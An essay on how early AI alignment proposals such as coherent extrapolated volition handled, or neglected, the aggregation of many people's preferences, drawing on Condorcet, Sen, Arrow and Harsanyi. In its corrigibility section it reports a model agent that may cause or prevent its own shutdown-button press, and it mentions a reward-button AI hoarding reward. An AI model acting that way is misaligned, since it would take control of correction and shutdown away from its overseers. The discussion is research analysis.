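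The defence fails because coherence does not mean unanimity. Six billion people agree unanimously about very little, and in Yudkowsky's example a strong preference held by 10% of humanity outweighs a weaker one held by 60%. Presumably the same 10% would not outweigh 89% if they felt only slightly more strongly. Any rule that sets the threshold between these cases is an aggregation rule.

### Majorities, minorities and rights

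Yudkowsky also considered how a majority might abuse its power. Readers asked him why the AI shouldn't follow each individual's volition separately, to avoid a tyranny of the majority. He replied that a collective process could later hand power to individuals, but a process that began with individuals could never become collective. It would also have to define an individual from the start. An infant's extrapolated wishes, taken alone, might not include growing up into anything we would recognise as a person, and he suspected that the other 95% of humanity would want to step in.

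Yudkowsky then considers a much worse case, in which only 20% of people care about being kind. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with computing power do what they like with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to rewrite the process so that it no longer counted the 20%. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but declines to prohibit it in advance, because programmers who added their own bill of rights would be taking over the world. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop it but can't change it.

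One reader, Christian Rovner, wasn't satisfied. He wanted a libertarian minority to have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky answered that choosing libertarianism for humanity was itself an imposition. After several exchanges, Rovner understood the reply but still felt uncomfortable.

Sen had proved a theorem about this conflict in 1970. In his example, a prudish person and a lewd person have one copy of a racy novel between them:

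| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each person has the right to decide whether to read the book, then "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", because Prude would rather not, and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it", because Lewd would like to. But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it" (Lewd thinks it would do Prude good), so the three comparisons form a cycle.

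Sen proved that no rule that accepts every combination of rankings can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter. His theorem bears directly on Rovner's argument with Yudkowsky, though neither man mentioned it. Yudkowsky guessed that the system humanity chose to replace CEV would have a built-in bill of rights. Those rights would sometimes conflict with what everybody wants. People might avoid these conflicts by waiving or trading rights, but somebody would have to decide whether to allow that.

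Yudkowsky says early on that coherence is not a simple question of majority vote. When Samantha Atkins, another reader, asks whether a few wise people might have better goals than the rest, he replies that deciding how to judge wisdom would still take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions. But there are more than two ways to judge wisdom, so that vote could produce a Condorcet cycle.

He was stricter about a related danger, that the programmers might gerrymander by searching for a result that suited them, and he set a limit of about three tries. If people's wishes failed to cohere, he would let the AI extrapolate further or evaluate things in a different order, and then give up if neither worked. If humanity at large turned out badly, he would let the programmers start again from a different base, such as an idealised generic human. The worry was sensible, but even three tries can leave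 a lot of choice. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, three voting rules were enough to elect every candidate on the ballot.

### The rules he demoted two days later

By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky no longer stood by the coherence rules. Two days after the first draft, he had realised that he was mixing up two purposes. CEV could be a system for people to live under, which he called "a Nice Place to Live", or an "initial dynamic", a starting process used only to find out what system humanity wants. He decided that it was an initial dynamic, and that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the Nice Place to Live.

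His reason was that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the process completely. He wrote that the old rules might still appear in the initial dynamic, provided they didn't create too much inertia.

That's a good point about constitutions, but it removes the essay's only aggregation procedure from the step that most needs one. The initial dynamic has to combine everybody's wishes before there is any other system to appeal to, and "a sufficiently strong win" gives no threshold and no way to measure strength. The same year, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson published a paper on the closely related question of which voting rules would survive a vote, held under those same rules, on whether to replace them.

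Yudkowsky's 2004 essay shows that early alignment work did not always assume a single principal. He discussed weighted voting, supermajorities, minority rights, disenfranchisement and constitutional amendment. These topics make up a fair part of a course in social choice, but he did not use the theory's results.

### Other plans to serve everyone

The plans that followed CEV also had many principals. Tarleton's 2010 variant had everyone's extrapolated selves negotiate, and Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* searched for a set of goals and beliefs close to those of the whole population.

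Goertzel mainly objected to CEV's use of extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and wants to murder him, but a wiser Fred would be horrified, so the AI shouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Goertzel changed the example so that Fred wants to marry Susie for reasons a wiser Fred would reject. Goertzel thought most people would object to an AI that cancelled the wedding on those grounds. His own system would change only as people themselves changed.

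He also had a technical worry. In experiments with a reasoning program, he started from inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. Sometimes the result was very far from the original beliefs, even when a consistent set was close by. He admitted that this wasn't quite the same as CEV, but took it as a warning about improving a mind step by step.

Giving up extrapolation makes aggregation harder, because Goertzel's AI has to work with people's disagreements largely as they are. In the comments under his post, Tim Tyler asked whether the plan was for a benevolent government that regards all citizens equally, and whether that was likely. He had noticed that counting everyone equally is a choice the AI's builders might not make.

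In 2012 Goertzel revised his proposal because he thought readers were confusing aggregation with averaging. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* describes the new version as a "conceptual blend" of different people's values, a term he took from research on creativity. A blend sounds more appealing than an average, but it is harder to program, because an average with an unspecified exponent is missing only one number.

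Yudkowsky returned to CEV in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital. It describes an AI that does what most existing humans would want, to the extent that they would want the same things. It illustrates helping a group with two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, you should pick a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide whose preference wins.

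Arbital also proposes a new way to handle an unkind majority. The AI would first work out the CEV of everybody on Earth. The project's contributors would then vote yes or no on the result through their own extrapolated volitions, with votes weighted by contribution. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. The contributors would vote again, and the AI would shut down if they rejected the second result. In 2004 the programmers had no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else, but this proposal gave them and the other contributors a veto.

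### One human, one robot

The formal models of the period fit the single-principal explanation much better. On the first page of his essay, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal depends on a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them. He refers to "users" in the plural, but there is only one button. If several people share it, they have to settle their differences before anyone presses it, so their disagreement never reaches the AI. Yudkowsky's concern was that such an AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of reward, which could happen just as easily with one user.

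Early work on corrigibility has the same structure. A corrigible AI lets its programmers correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a fourth co-author published a small mathematical model of the problem. In the model, an agent acts, makes an observation that may include someone pressing a shutdown button, and then acts again. The obvious design has the agent use one utility function normally and switch to another, which rewards shutting down, if the button is pressed. But such an agent may try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which utility function it expects to score higher on.

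The paper refers to programmers in the plural, but its model represents them only as a button, so they can't disagree about whether to press it. With two real programmers, someone would have to decide whether either could shut the system down alone or both had to agree. If either could act alone, each would have a veto over keeping the system running.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced in 2016, is the clearest case. It is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. They act in the same world and both try to maximise the same quantity:

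$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and the robot's actions, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\theta$ represents what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, so the robot has to learn it by watching and helping. One result is that the human can sometimes teach better by acting in a way that makes $\theta$ obvious than by doing the task as well as possible.

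This set-up avoids the problems of aggregation and strategic misreporting by assuming a single human. If two humans want different things, there are two values of $\theta$ and no shared quantity to maximise until somebody combines them. The robot could add the two rewards together, but only if they are on a common scale. Each human also has a reason to exaggerate, as voters do under the Borda rule, whereas a single H has no reason to mislead R because they share the same reward.

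Critch and Krueger (2020) named this assumption in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They classify situations by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, with the humans first. When one person delegates tasks to one system, the situation is single/single. When several people share one system, it is multi/single, which is where social choice theory has most to offer. Single/multi and multi/multi situations involve several AI systems.

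They concluded that much of the technical research people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk from AI, under names like "AI safety", had focused on single/single delegation. This was their judgment rather than a count, and both wanted more work on the other categories, but it is consistent with the models above and with the table of contents of MIRI's agenda.

Critch and Krueger also suggest why researchers might have started with a single principal. The case is conceptually simpler, and getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still hard. Human extinction would also be a failure to do what people wanted, however their preferences were combined. But Critch and Krueger doubt that the simple case would last. Outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't discussed this because they never really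 expected to succeed.

The single-principal assumption is harder to pin down because their definition of a "single human stakeholder" includes any institution organised and united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. They call it an open question when an institution meets that condition, and it is also a question for social choice theory. Condorcet's three voters can't count as one stakeholder when they choose among A, B and C, because their majority preferences don't form a ranking. A researcher who writes "the human" and means a company, or who represents a team of programmers by a button, has assumed that some unstated rule has already combined the members' preferences.

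Early formal models mostly did assume a single principal, but the stated goals did not, and often the same people wrote both. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would serve six billion people, and eleven years later he helped write a model with one button, though he hadn't forgotten about everyone else. The models also can't fully explain why the field ignored social choice theory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared in 2016, at the very end of the period of neglect, so it can't be the reason anyone overlooked Arrow in 2004 or 2010.

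### One person can need an aggregation rule too

Arbital has a counterexample to the claim that a single human gives a researcher nothing to aggregate. Someone choosing a pizza prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One person's preferences can therefore form the same kind of cycle that Condorcet found in majority votes.

Some people have circular preferences. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each candidate beat one rival on two of the three qualities and lost to the other on two. Seventeen students gave circular answers. They seem to have applied majority rule to the qualities, choosing whichever candidate was better on two of the three.

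Arbital offers several ways for an AI to help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. The AI could find out which topping they would choose if offered all three, which one they would enjoy most, or what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. It could also let them order and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. These approaches are all sensible, but they could easily lead to different orders.

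The passage of time causes a similar problem. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel pointed out that Fred could grow into many different future Freds, and that the method used to average them might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. In their article on one person's idealised selves, crazy88 and Muehlhauser discussed the same problem, which the philosopher David Sobel called "too many voices". An AI could listen to one self and ignore the rest, making that self a dictator in Arrow's terms, but they thought the choice of self would be arbitrary. They also noted that working out what humanity wants might require first working out what each person wants. If so, CEV needs an aggregation rule twice, first to combine each person's possible selves and then to combine different people.

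People can also be unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gives the example of someone torn between total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average. They must decide whether to take an action that would raise the total by 5 units but lower the average by 2, perhaps by creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else.

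If a unit of total happiness is worth the same as a unit of average happiness, the action is worthwhile when $5p > 2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of total utilitarianism. This means $p$ must be above 2/7, or about 29%. But nothing determines how much one unit is worth in terms of the other, which is the problem of interpersonal comparison applied to theories instead of people. If a unit of average happiness is worth ten units of total happiness, the condition becomes $5p > 20(1-p)$, and $p$ must be above 80%.

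Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a parliament of moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism would live selfishly most of the time. But the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on every other issue for more influence on the one they care about most, so the person might donate part of their income to reducing existential risk.

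In an ordinary parliament, the 90% could ignore the 10%. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, so even a small bloc has something to bargain with. The parliament always takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. Bostrom called the idea a kind of metaphor and asked readers to improve it.

Readers on LessWrong tried to formalise the parliamentary model. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* called it "under-specified" and proposed working on it as a group. A later working paper, *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, drops the deception about the lottery and uses actual proportional chances voting, in which a lottery picks the winner according to vote share. It also treats rival approaches to moral uncertainty as parliaments with different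 rules and procedures, which turns the question of how one person should act into a question about voting rules.

Meanwhile, others had applied the parliament idea to groups of people. Arbital uses it to argue that vegans wouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Most people would have little interest in hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group could use its share of influence to stop it.

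But the same mechanism also helps people who care intensely about doing harm. Thomas Cederborg noticed this, and Yudkowsky added Cederborg's argument to Arbital in 2023. If talks in the parliament fail, each member has a chance of becoming dictator in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. An ordinary person who refuses to deal with them can expect at best $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, which is slightly worse than the 0 that person would get from a future that gives them nothing. So the 1% can demand everything in return for not creating hell, and the rest should agree.

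Tarleton's negotiation left open what would happen if there was no deal. The parliament specifies what would happen, but the result is disastrous. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

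## The decision to put off the question of whose values count

A researcher can know that an AI will have to serve many people, and even know some of the theory about combining their wishes, but still decide to work on something else first. Yudkowsky made that decision openly in his 2004 essay proposing CEV. On the first page, he warned readers to beware of things that are fun to argue about, by which he meant the essay's own topic.

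If alignment researchers neglected social choice theory because they put off the question of whose values count, they may have had the other six billion people in mind and simply thought that the question could wait.

### Three problems in order of difficulty

Yudkowsky split Friendly AI into three problems. The easiest, in theory, was keeping an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrites its own code. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and CEV was his answer to that problem. The hardest was specifying a goal that didn't automatically wipe out humanity. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

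He argued, roughly, that the designer's intentions make no difference to what happens if nobody solves the hard part. But it's much easier to talk about what you want than about how to get it, just as it's easier to explain why you want to fly to London than to explain how a Boeing 747 works. People drift towards whatever is easiest to argue about, so he thought debates about the AI's values would take effort away from the hard part. He compared such debates to planning the victory party before the revolution.

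Readers sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that humanity would be just as dead as if the AI had made smiley faces. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, because he thought they were far more likely to build one first.

Yudkowsky didn't think the choice of goal was unimportant. He wrote that a project could fail "just as easily on the last step" as on the first, and that most successful revolutions had gone wrong by not being nice. Since every step has to go right, a simple model multiplies the chances:

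$$P(\text{good outcome}) = p \times q$$

Here $p$ is the chance of solving the technical problems, and $q$ is the chance that the AI then has a good goal. Suppose $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 50%, which gives a 2.5% chance of a good outcome. Adding ten percentage points to $p$ raises this to 7.5%, but adding ten points to $q$ raises it only to 3%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why someone pessimistic about the technical problems would want to work on those first. The argument has a gap, though, because it compares equal improvements rather than equal amounts of work. Suppose a month of effort could add ten points to $q$ but only half a point to $p$. Spending the month on $q$ would then give 3%, compared with 2.75% for $p$. The case for postponing social choice theory therefore depends partly on how much work it would have required, and economists had already done a lot of that work by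 2004.

### Ten dollars for 48 hours

Yudkowsky backed up his warning by requiring people on SL4, a mailing list where people discussed Friendly AI, to donate to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) before arguing about what CEV would decide or what kind of world it would create. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month and $200 bought a year. For $1,000, a donor could argue until the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world. Past donations counted toward these amounts.

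Yudkowsky charged nothing for pointing out problems or discussing the technical side. He expected people to abuse this exemption by speculating as usual and adding "which could be a problem if", and he promised to notice and charge them.

Subscribers to the list had to pay to raise questions such as whether CEV would favour Democrats or Republicans, but not to ask how the AI should combine people's wishes. A subscriber would have owed nothing for writing that majority preferences can form a cycle, because that would have been pointing out a problem.

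Yudkowsky told his readers to focus on the structure of Friendly AI, not its content. He credited this habit with leading him to CEV. When he was younger, he had avoided deciding what was moral and had worked instead on how an AI's goals could stay correctable. Once he had a language for describing solutions, he found it much easier to think of one. By this standard, social choice theory is about structure, since Condorcet's cycle is the same whatever the three options are.

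As written, Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to neglect social choice theory. It may still have discouraged people, since someone who had heard that debates about values are a trap might not check whether a particular debate was an exception. But many people in those circles kept discussing how to combine values, including Tarleton, Goertzel and the forum posters who wrote about Arrow's theorem.

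He was probably right that such debates can be a distraction, and even critics of postponement have said something similar. In the overview *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored social choice as neglected, Critch (2020) complained that discussions of AI ethics often turn into debates about edge cases on which people disagree. Critch and Krueger concentrated on preventing human extinction partly because almost everyone can agree on that goal, and they declined to discuss what it means for an AI to benefit humanity. They put off the question of what is good for people but still wanted researchers to study how several people could share control of one AI, so postponing the first question does not require postponing the second.

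### Decisions that come before the AI runs

Baum argues that designers can't leave standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI, which means they can put those decisions off only until launch. He also suggests a less flattering motive, which he calls the abstention justification. Some designers would rather not deal with ethical questions, so they leave them to society and hope that the resulting AI is ethical.

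Yudkowsky had conceded much of this in advance. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he expected the programmers' choices to make a huge difference. But he hoped the starting point would matter less once humanity could replace it with something better. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different final systems, each the best by its own standard, and this did not worry him as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

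The example with 23 voters, in which three voting rules elect three different candidates, shows how this could happen. Suppose the voters are choosing the rule for all future votes, and candidates A, B and C are instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Borda rule. If they start with instant runoff, A wins, so they keep instant runoff. If they start with ranked pairs or the Borda rule, they likewise keep the rule they started with. Whoever picks the first rule therefore also determines which rule is used from then on, even though the voters are free to change it.

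Yudkowsky could reply that all three rules are respectable and any of them would do. That's reasonable if they would all produce decent results. It's less reassuring given his own example of a majority that votes to stop counting the other 20% of humanity, because a lot could then depend on whether the starting rule allows that vote.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

He also wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI, so he left the content of people's values open. He wrote that two careful projects with different moral views could agree not to care about the difference as long as they didn't know whether they would still disagree after learning more.

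Arbital illustrates this with two scientists whose estimates of the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants to build an AI that believes the other's figure or a compromise halfway between. But they can agree to build an AI that works out the mass from evidence, and they will agree more easily before it gives an answer.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what a group wants can depend on the method used to combine its members' wishes, while an electron's mass doesn't depend on which sound method scientists use to measure it. People who know this can argue about the method before any AI has produced a result.

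In a comment on the same article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about whom to include. In his example, Alice wants to give equal weight to everybody now alive, while Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have lived in the future. Christiano didn't think any of these choices was obvious enough for everyone to settle on it.

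He added that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This is an odd choice if the aim is to avoid a fight, because it makes the people best placed to start one much worse off. They might accept equality on principle, but then the proposal relies on their fairness as well as their ignorance of the result.

### A smaller AI first

In 2004, the question could wait only until the programmers switched on an AI that would carry out CEV. Arbital's article on CEV puts it off further, calling the proposal far too challenging for any project's first attempt at a machine smarter than people. The article recommends building a more limited system first if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, is 20 years away or less. Everyone on the project would agree to try CEV next, once the first AI had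 dealt with the immediate danger.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. If someone tells it to paint one car pink, it should paint that car and stop. It can check with its users before and during the job, and it needs only enough power to do what they ask. It also needs to understand much less about human values, since it may be easier to describe a safe way to cure cancer than to describe everything people care about. Even so, the suggested improvement is only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

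In *Limited AGI*, a companion page, Yudkowsky suggests keeping such a system's powers limited by the principle "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that the search finds the right answer. The advice on values is much the same, which is to avoid asking an AI what humanity wants until it is necessary.

But somebody still has to give the orders. Arbital acknowledges that a task-directed AI would tempt its users to abuse their power for as long as they had it, whereas with an AI that acts on its own the temptation comes mainly during development. The article links to more than a dozen further topics, including how to limit side effects and when to check with the user, but none is about two users who disagree. If one asks for a pink car and the other for a blue one, the AI needs a rule for choosing, as the family's holiday assistant did.

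A task big enough to remove a threat to the whole world would also affect billions of people who had no say in it. Limiting what an AI does makes its job easier to specify, but doesn't settle whose values should count.

Yudkowsky saw a danger of this kind, that people might cross problems off the list too early. He advised them to think first about an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, list all the problems it raises, and only then check which become easier with a task-directed AI. Someone who starts with an AI that paints a car could easily forget the problem of how to combine people's wishes, which is obvious for an AI that serves everyone alive.

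This advice came too late to explain most of the neglect. Yudkowsky last edited *Limited AGI* in February 2017, and by then the plan for an AI that would act on everyone's wishes from the start was more than twelve years old.

### One operator at a time

A year later, Christiano (2018) put much of the question outside the definition of alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI aligned with its operator H if the AI is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition covers the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but leaves out the problem of finding out which thing is right.

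If H prefers oranges, an assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them is still aligned, since it was trying to please H. Christiano kept such mistakes separate because a broader definition would include many problems he considered "much less urgent" and likely to need quite different techniques. He had previously used "alignment" more broadly, to include efforts to clarify what people value.

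There is a good case for the narrower usage, since people who want to solve one problem need a name for it. Christiano said he had no strong view on whether that name should be "alignment". But students who learn the field from this definition may never notice that researchers decided another problem was less urgent, a decision those researchers could still reverse.

Even this definition requires aggregating preferences when H is a group. Christiano wrote that "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. If H were Condorcet's three voters, the AI would have nothing definite to try to do until somebody chose an aggregation rule.

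### When other people want a share

Critch and Krueger based their doubts about the one-operator case on what they called the multiplicity thesis. According to this thesis, soon after people learn how one person can effectively delegate to one powerful AI, others will have reasons to seek a share of control over it or build their own. The AI's creators could make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that saw what it could do would want to reproduce it.

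When AI systems are sold or imitated, there end up being many of them with different owners, and bargaining and conflict may matter more than voting. Voting matters more when many people share control of one system, because they need some rule for deciding what it does. If the thesis is right, postponing the question of whose values count means facing it at a bad time. The AI already works and everybody can see what they stand to gain or lose, so they no longer have the ignorance that Yudkowsky hoped would keep the peace.

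An optimist could reply that people might handle this without new technical research, and Critch and Krueger take this reply seriously. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have no formal hierarchy and work by "rough consensus and running code".

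On the other side, they cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause, and the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow. They conclude that it's wise to study the technical problems before anyone urgently needs the answers, because pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome.

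Fourteen years may be quick for a treaty, but it's a long time in AI. The internet example is better. "Rough consensus" is itself an aggregation rule, so the example doesn't show that people can do without one, but it does show that a group can find a rule that works well enough without proving theorems about it.

Critch also considered leaving these questions for future AI systems to solve and called it "a terrible idea". If people haven't studied social choice themselves, they will find it harder to tell whether an AI's answers are reasonable. He thought delay had a political drawback too, because a company can more easily call a public demand impossible when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when the method already exists.

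Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that once an AI can serve one person, a firm or government can use the same techniques to make it serve an organisation, and that AI systems representing individuals can take part in markets and democracies. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but he expected that the work mostly wouldn't look like AI research, and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

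Another commenter, Koen Holtman, had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. Such companies must document how they develop and test their products, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if it finds the process inadequate. Holtman thought governments could impose the same rules on developers of other powerful AI systems without any new technology.

Critch replied that giving everybody a loyal and powerful assistant wouldn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted developers to make AI systems transparent and visibly fair from the start, so that they would fit into society.

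Christiano's division of labour makes sense for disputes between people who each have their own AI or who share ownership of one. Parliaments, courts and markets already handle such disputes, and social choice theorists can advise them without joining an AI lab. It works less well for disagreements that developers settle while training a model. In the college-advice chatbot example, training combined the customers' conflicting preferences before any institution could consider them, so somebody at the company needed to know that this was happening.

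### How far the idea reached

MIRI's 2014 research agenda fits well with the idea that researchers postponed the question of whose values count. Critch thought its authors clearly wanted to serve all of humanity, but he classed nearly all of its technical problems as being about getting an AI to do what a particular person or institution wants. The order of the problems had changed since 2004, though, when Yudkowsky ranked keeping a goal fixed through self-modification as the easiest of the three. The agenda gives a good deal of space to a similar problem, how an AI could trust a successor smarter than itself. Keeping a goal fixed had evidently turned out to be harder than Yudkowsky thought, and MIRI was still putting off the question of whose values count.

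Tarleton, Goertzel, and Muehlhauser and Helm took up the question of whose values count but still made very little use of social choice theory, so something other than putting off that question must explain why.

Outside MIRI's circle, there is less sign that anyone decided to wait. Baum links the abstention justification to AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that his field had shown little interest in its effects on society. Researchers who weren't interested in the question would not have needed an argument for postponing it. The narrow meaning of "alignment" didn't begin with postponement either. Critch traces it to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter about aligning an artificial agent with its user, which as far as he knew had nothing to do with human extinction.

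The clearest case beyond MIRI is Christiano. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. But he published his definition of alignment in 2018, after the period of neglect, and he hadn't developed his views in isolation from MIRI. He had argued with Yudkowsky at length in the comments on Arbital.

Before 2016, the documented decision to postpone the question was mainly MIRI's. One organisation's decision would explain very little in most fields, but Critch estimated in 2020 that about half the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, where only a small staff worked on it. A handful of people could therefore leave a subject out of much of the field by postponing it.

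## Expected utility theory as an answer already at hand

Those who did ask how to combine many people's values may have neglected voting theory because they thought they already had an answer. People around MIRI knew expected utility theory well, and it has its own aggregation rule, which is to multiply each person's utility by a weight and add up the results. A theorem from 1955 even seems to prove that no other rule is acceptable.

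### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory is about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for such choices. Completeness means that a person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* puts the other two axioms in plain words. Under independence, adding the same chance of some further lottery to both A and B doesn't change which is better. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

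Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the lottery with the highest average utility. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, applied the axioms to a group. Suppose every individual satisfies them, the group's own preferences satisfy them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that affects no choices:

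$$U(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(x)$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility from lottery $x$, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $c$ is the constant.

The proof is short. If each member gets the same utility from two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between lotteries $x$ and $y$, each member's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for $x$ and $y$. The group obeys the same axioms, so its utility is also halfway. The same averaging holds, with different weights, for a biased coin. A curved function would break this pattern somewhere, so the group's utility must be a straight-line function of the members' utilities, as in the formula.

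People who use the theorem often replace indifference with preference, requiring that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does. Alex Mennen did this in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, posted on LessWrong by January 2013. His version also requires a pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. He used the pair to derive Harsanyi's condition that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, then mixing a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B makes everyone prefer the mixture containing A. The group must then prefer it too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity the group can't strictly prefer B to A. Swapping C and D shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B either.

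Harsanyi's indifference condition allows weights of any sign, so an AI that tried to minimize total utility would satisfy it. Mennen's condition excludes that AI, but still allows one that gives a single person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. That person would be a dictator, which Arrow's conditions forbid. When a reader pointed this out, Mennen agreed that a rule can be a weighted sum of utilities and still be bad.

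### Ann's scale and Ben's

Even if everyone's weight has to be positive, the theorem doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary scales. Suppose Ann gets a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from option B, while Ben gets 0 from A and 0.6 from B. With equal weights, A wins by 1 to 0.6. Doubling Ben's utilities changes none of his choices, but it makes B win by 1.2 to 1.

Halving Ben's weight would cancel the change, so choosing the weights and choosing the scales are the same decision. Harsanyi wanted equal weights because he thought an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anybody. But as Johannes Treutlein pointed out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody can tell what equal weights are until they decide how to put everyone on a common scale.

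The obvious fix, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, just as the Borda rule does. Suppose there is also an option C, which Ben values at 1 and Ann at 0. Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so A still beats B by 1 to 0.6. If C becomes unavailable and the AI rescales over the remaining options, Ben's value for B rises to 1, and A and B tie. The comparison between A and B therefore depends on whether C is available. Readers of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* identified this as the reason that adding up rescaled utilities fails the conditions in Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem.

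With only two options, rescaling assigns 1 to the option a person prefers and 0 to the other, unless the person is indifferent. Adding the rescaled utilities then counts how many people prefer each option. An AI designer who used utilities to account for strength of feeling would have ended up with majority voting.

### "Better learn to like it"

Mennen's post is the best evidence from the period that someone working on CEV thought expected utility theory had answered the question. He began by saying that a Friendly AI would have to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function, and that the most straightforward way was to agree on a scale for each person's utility function and add them up. He told readers who disliked this that they had "better learn to like it", because any other method could lead the AI to a choice that was bad for everyone.

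He defended that claim in the comments with an example. Two people, x and y, have these utilities:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 |

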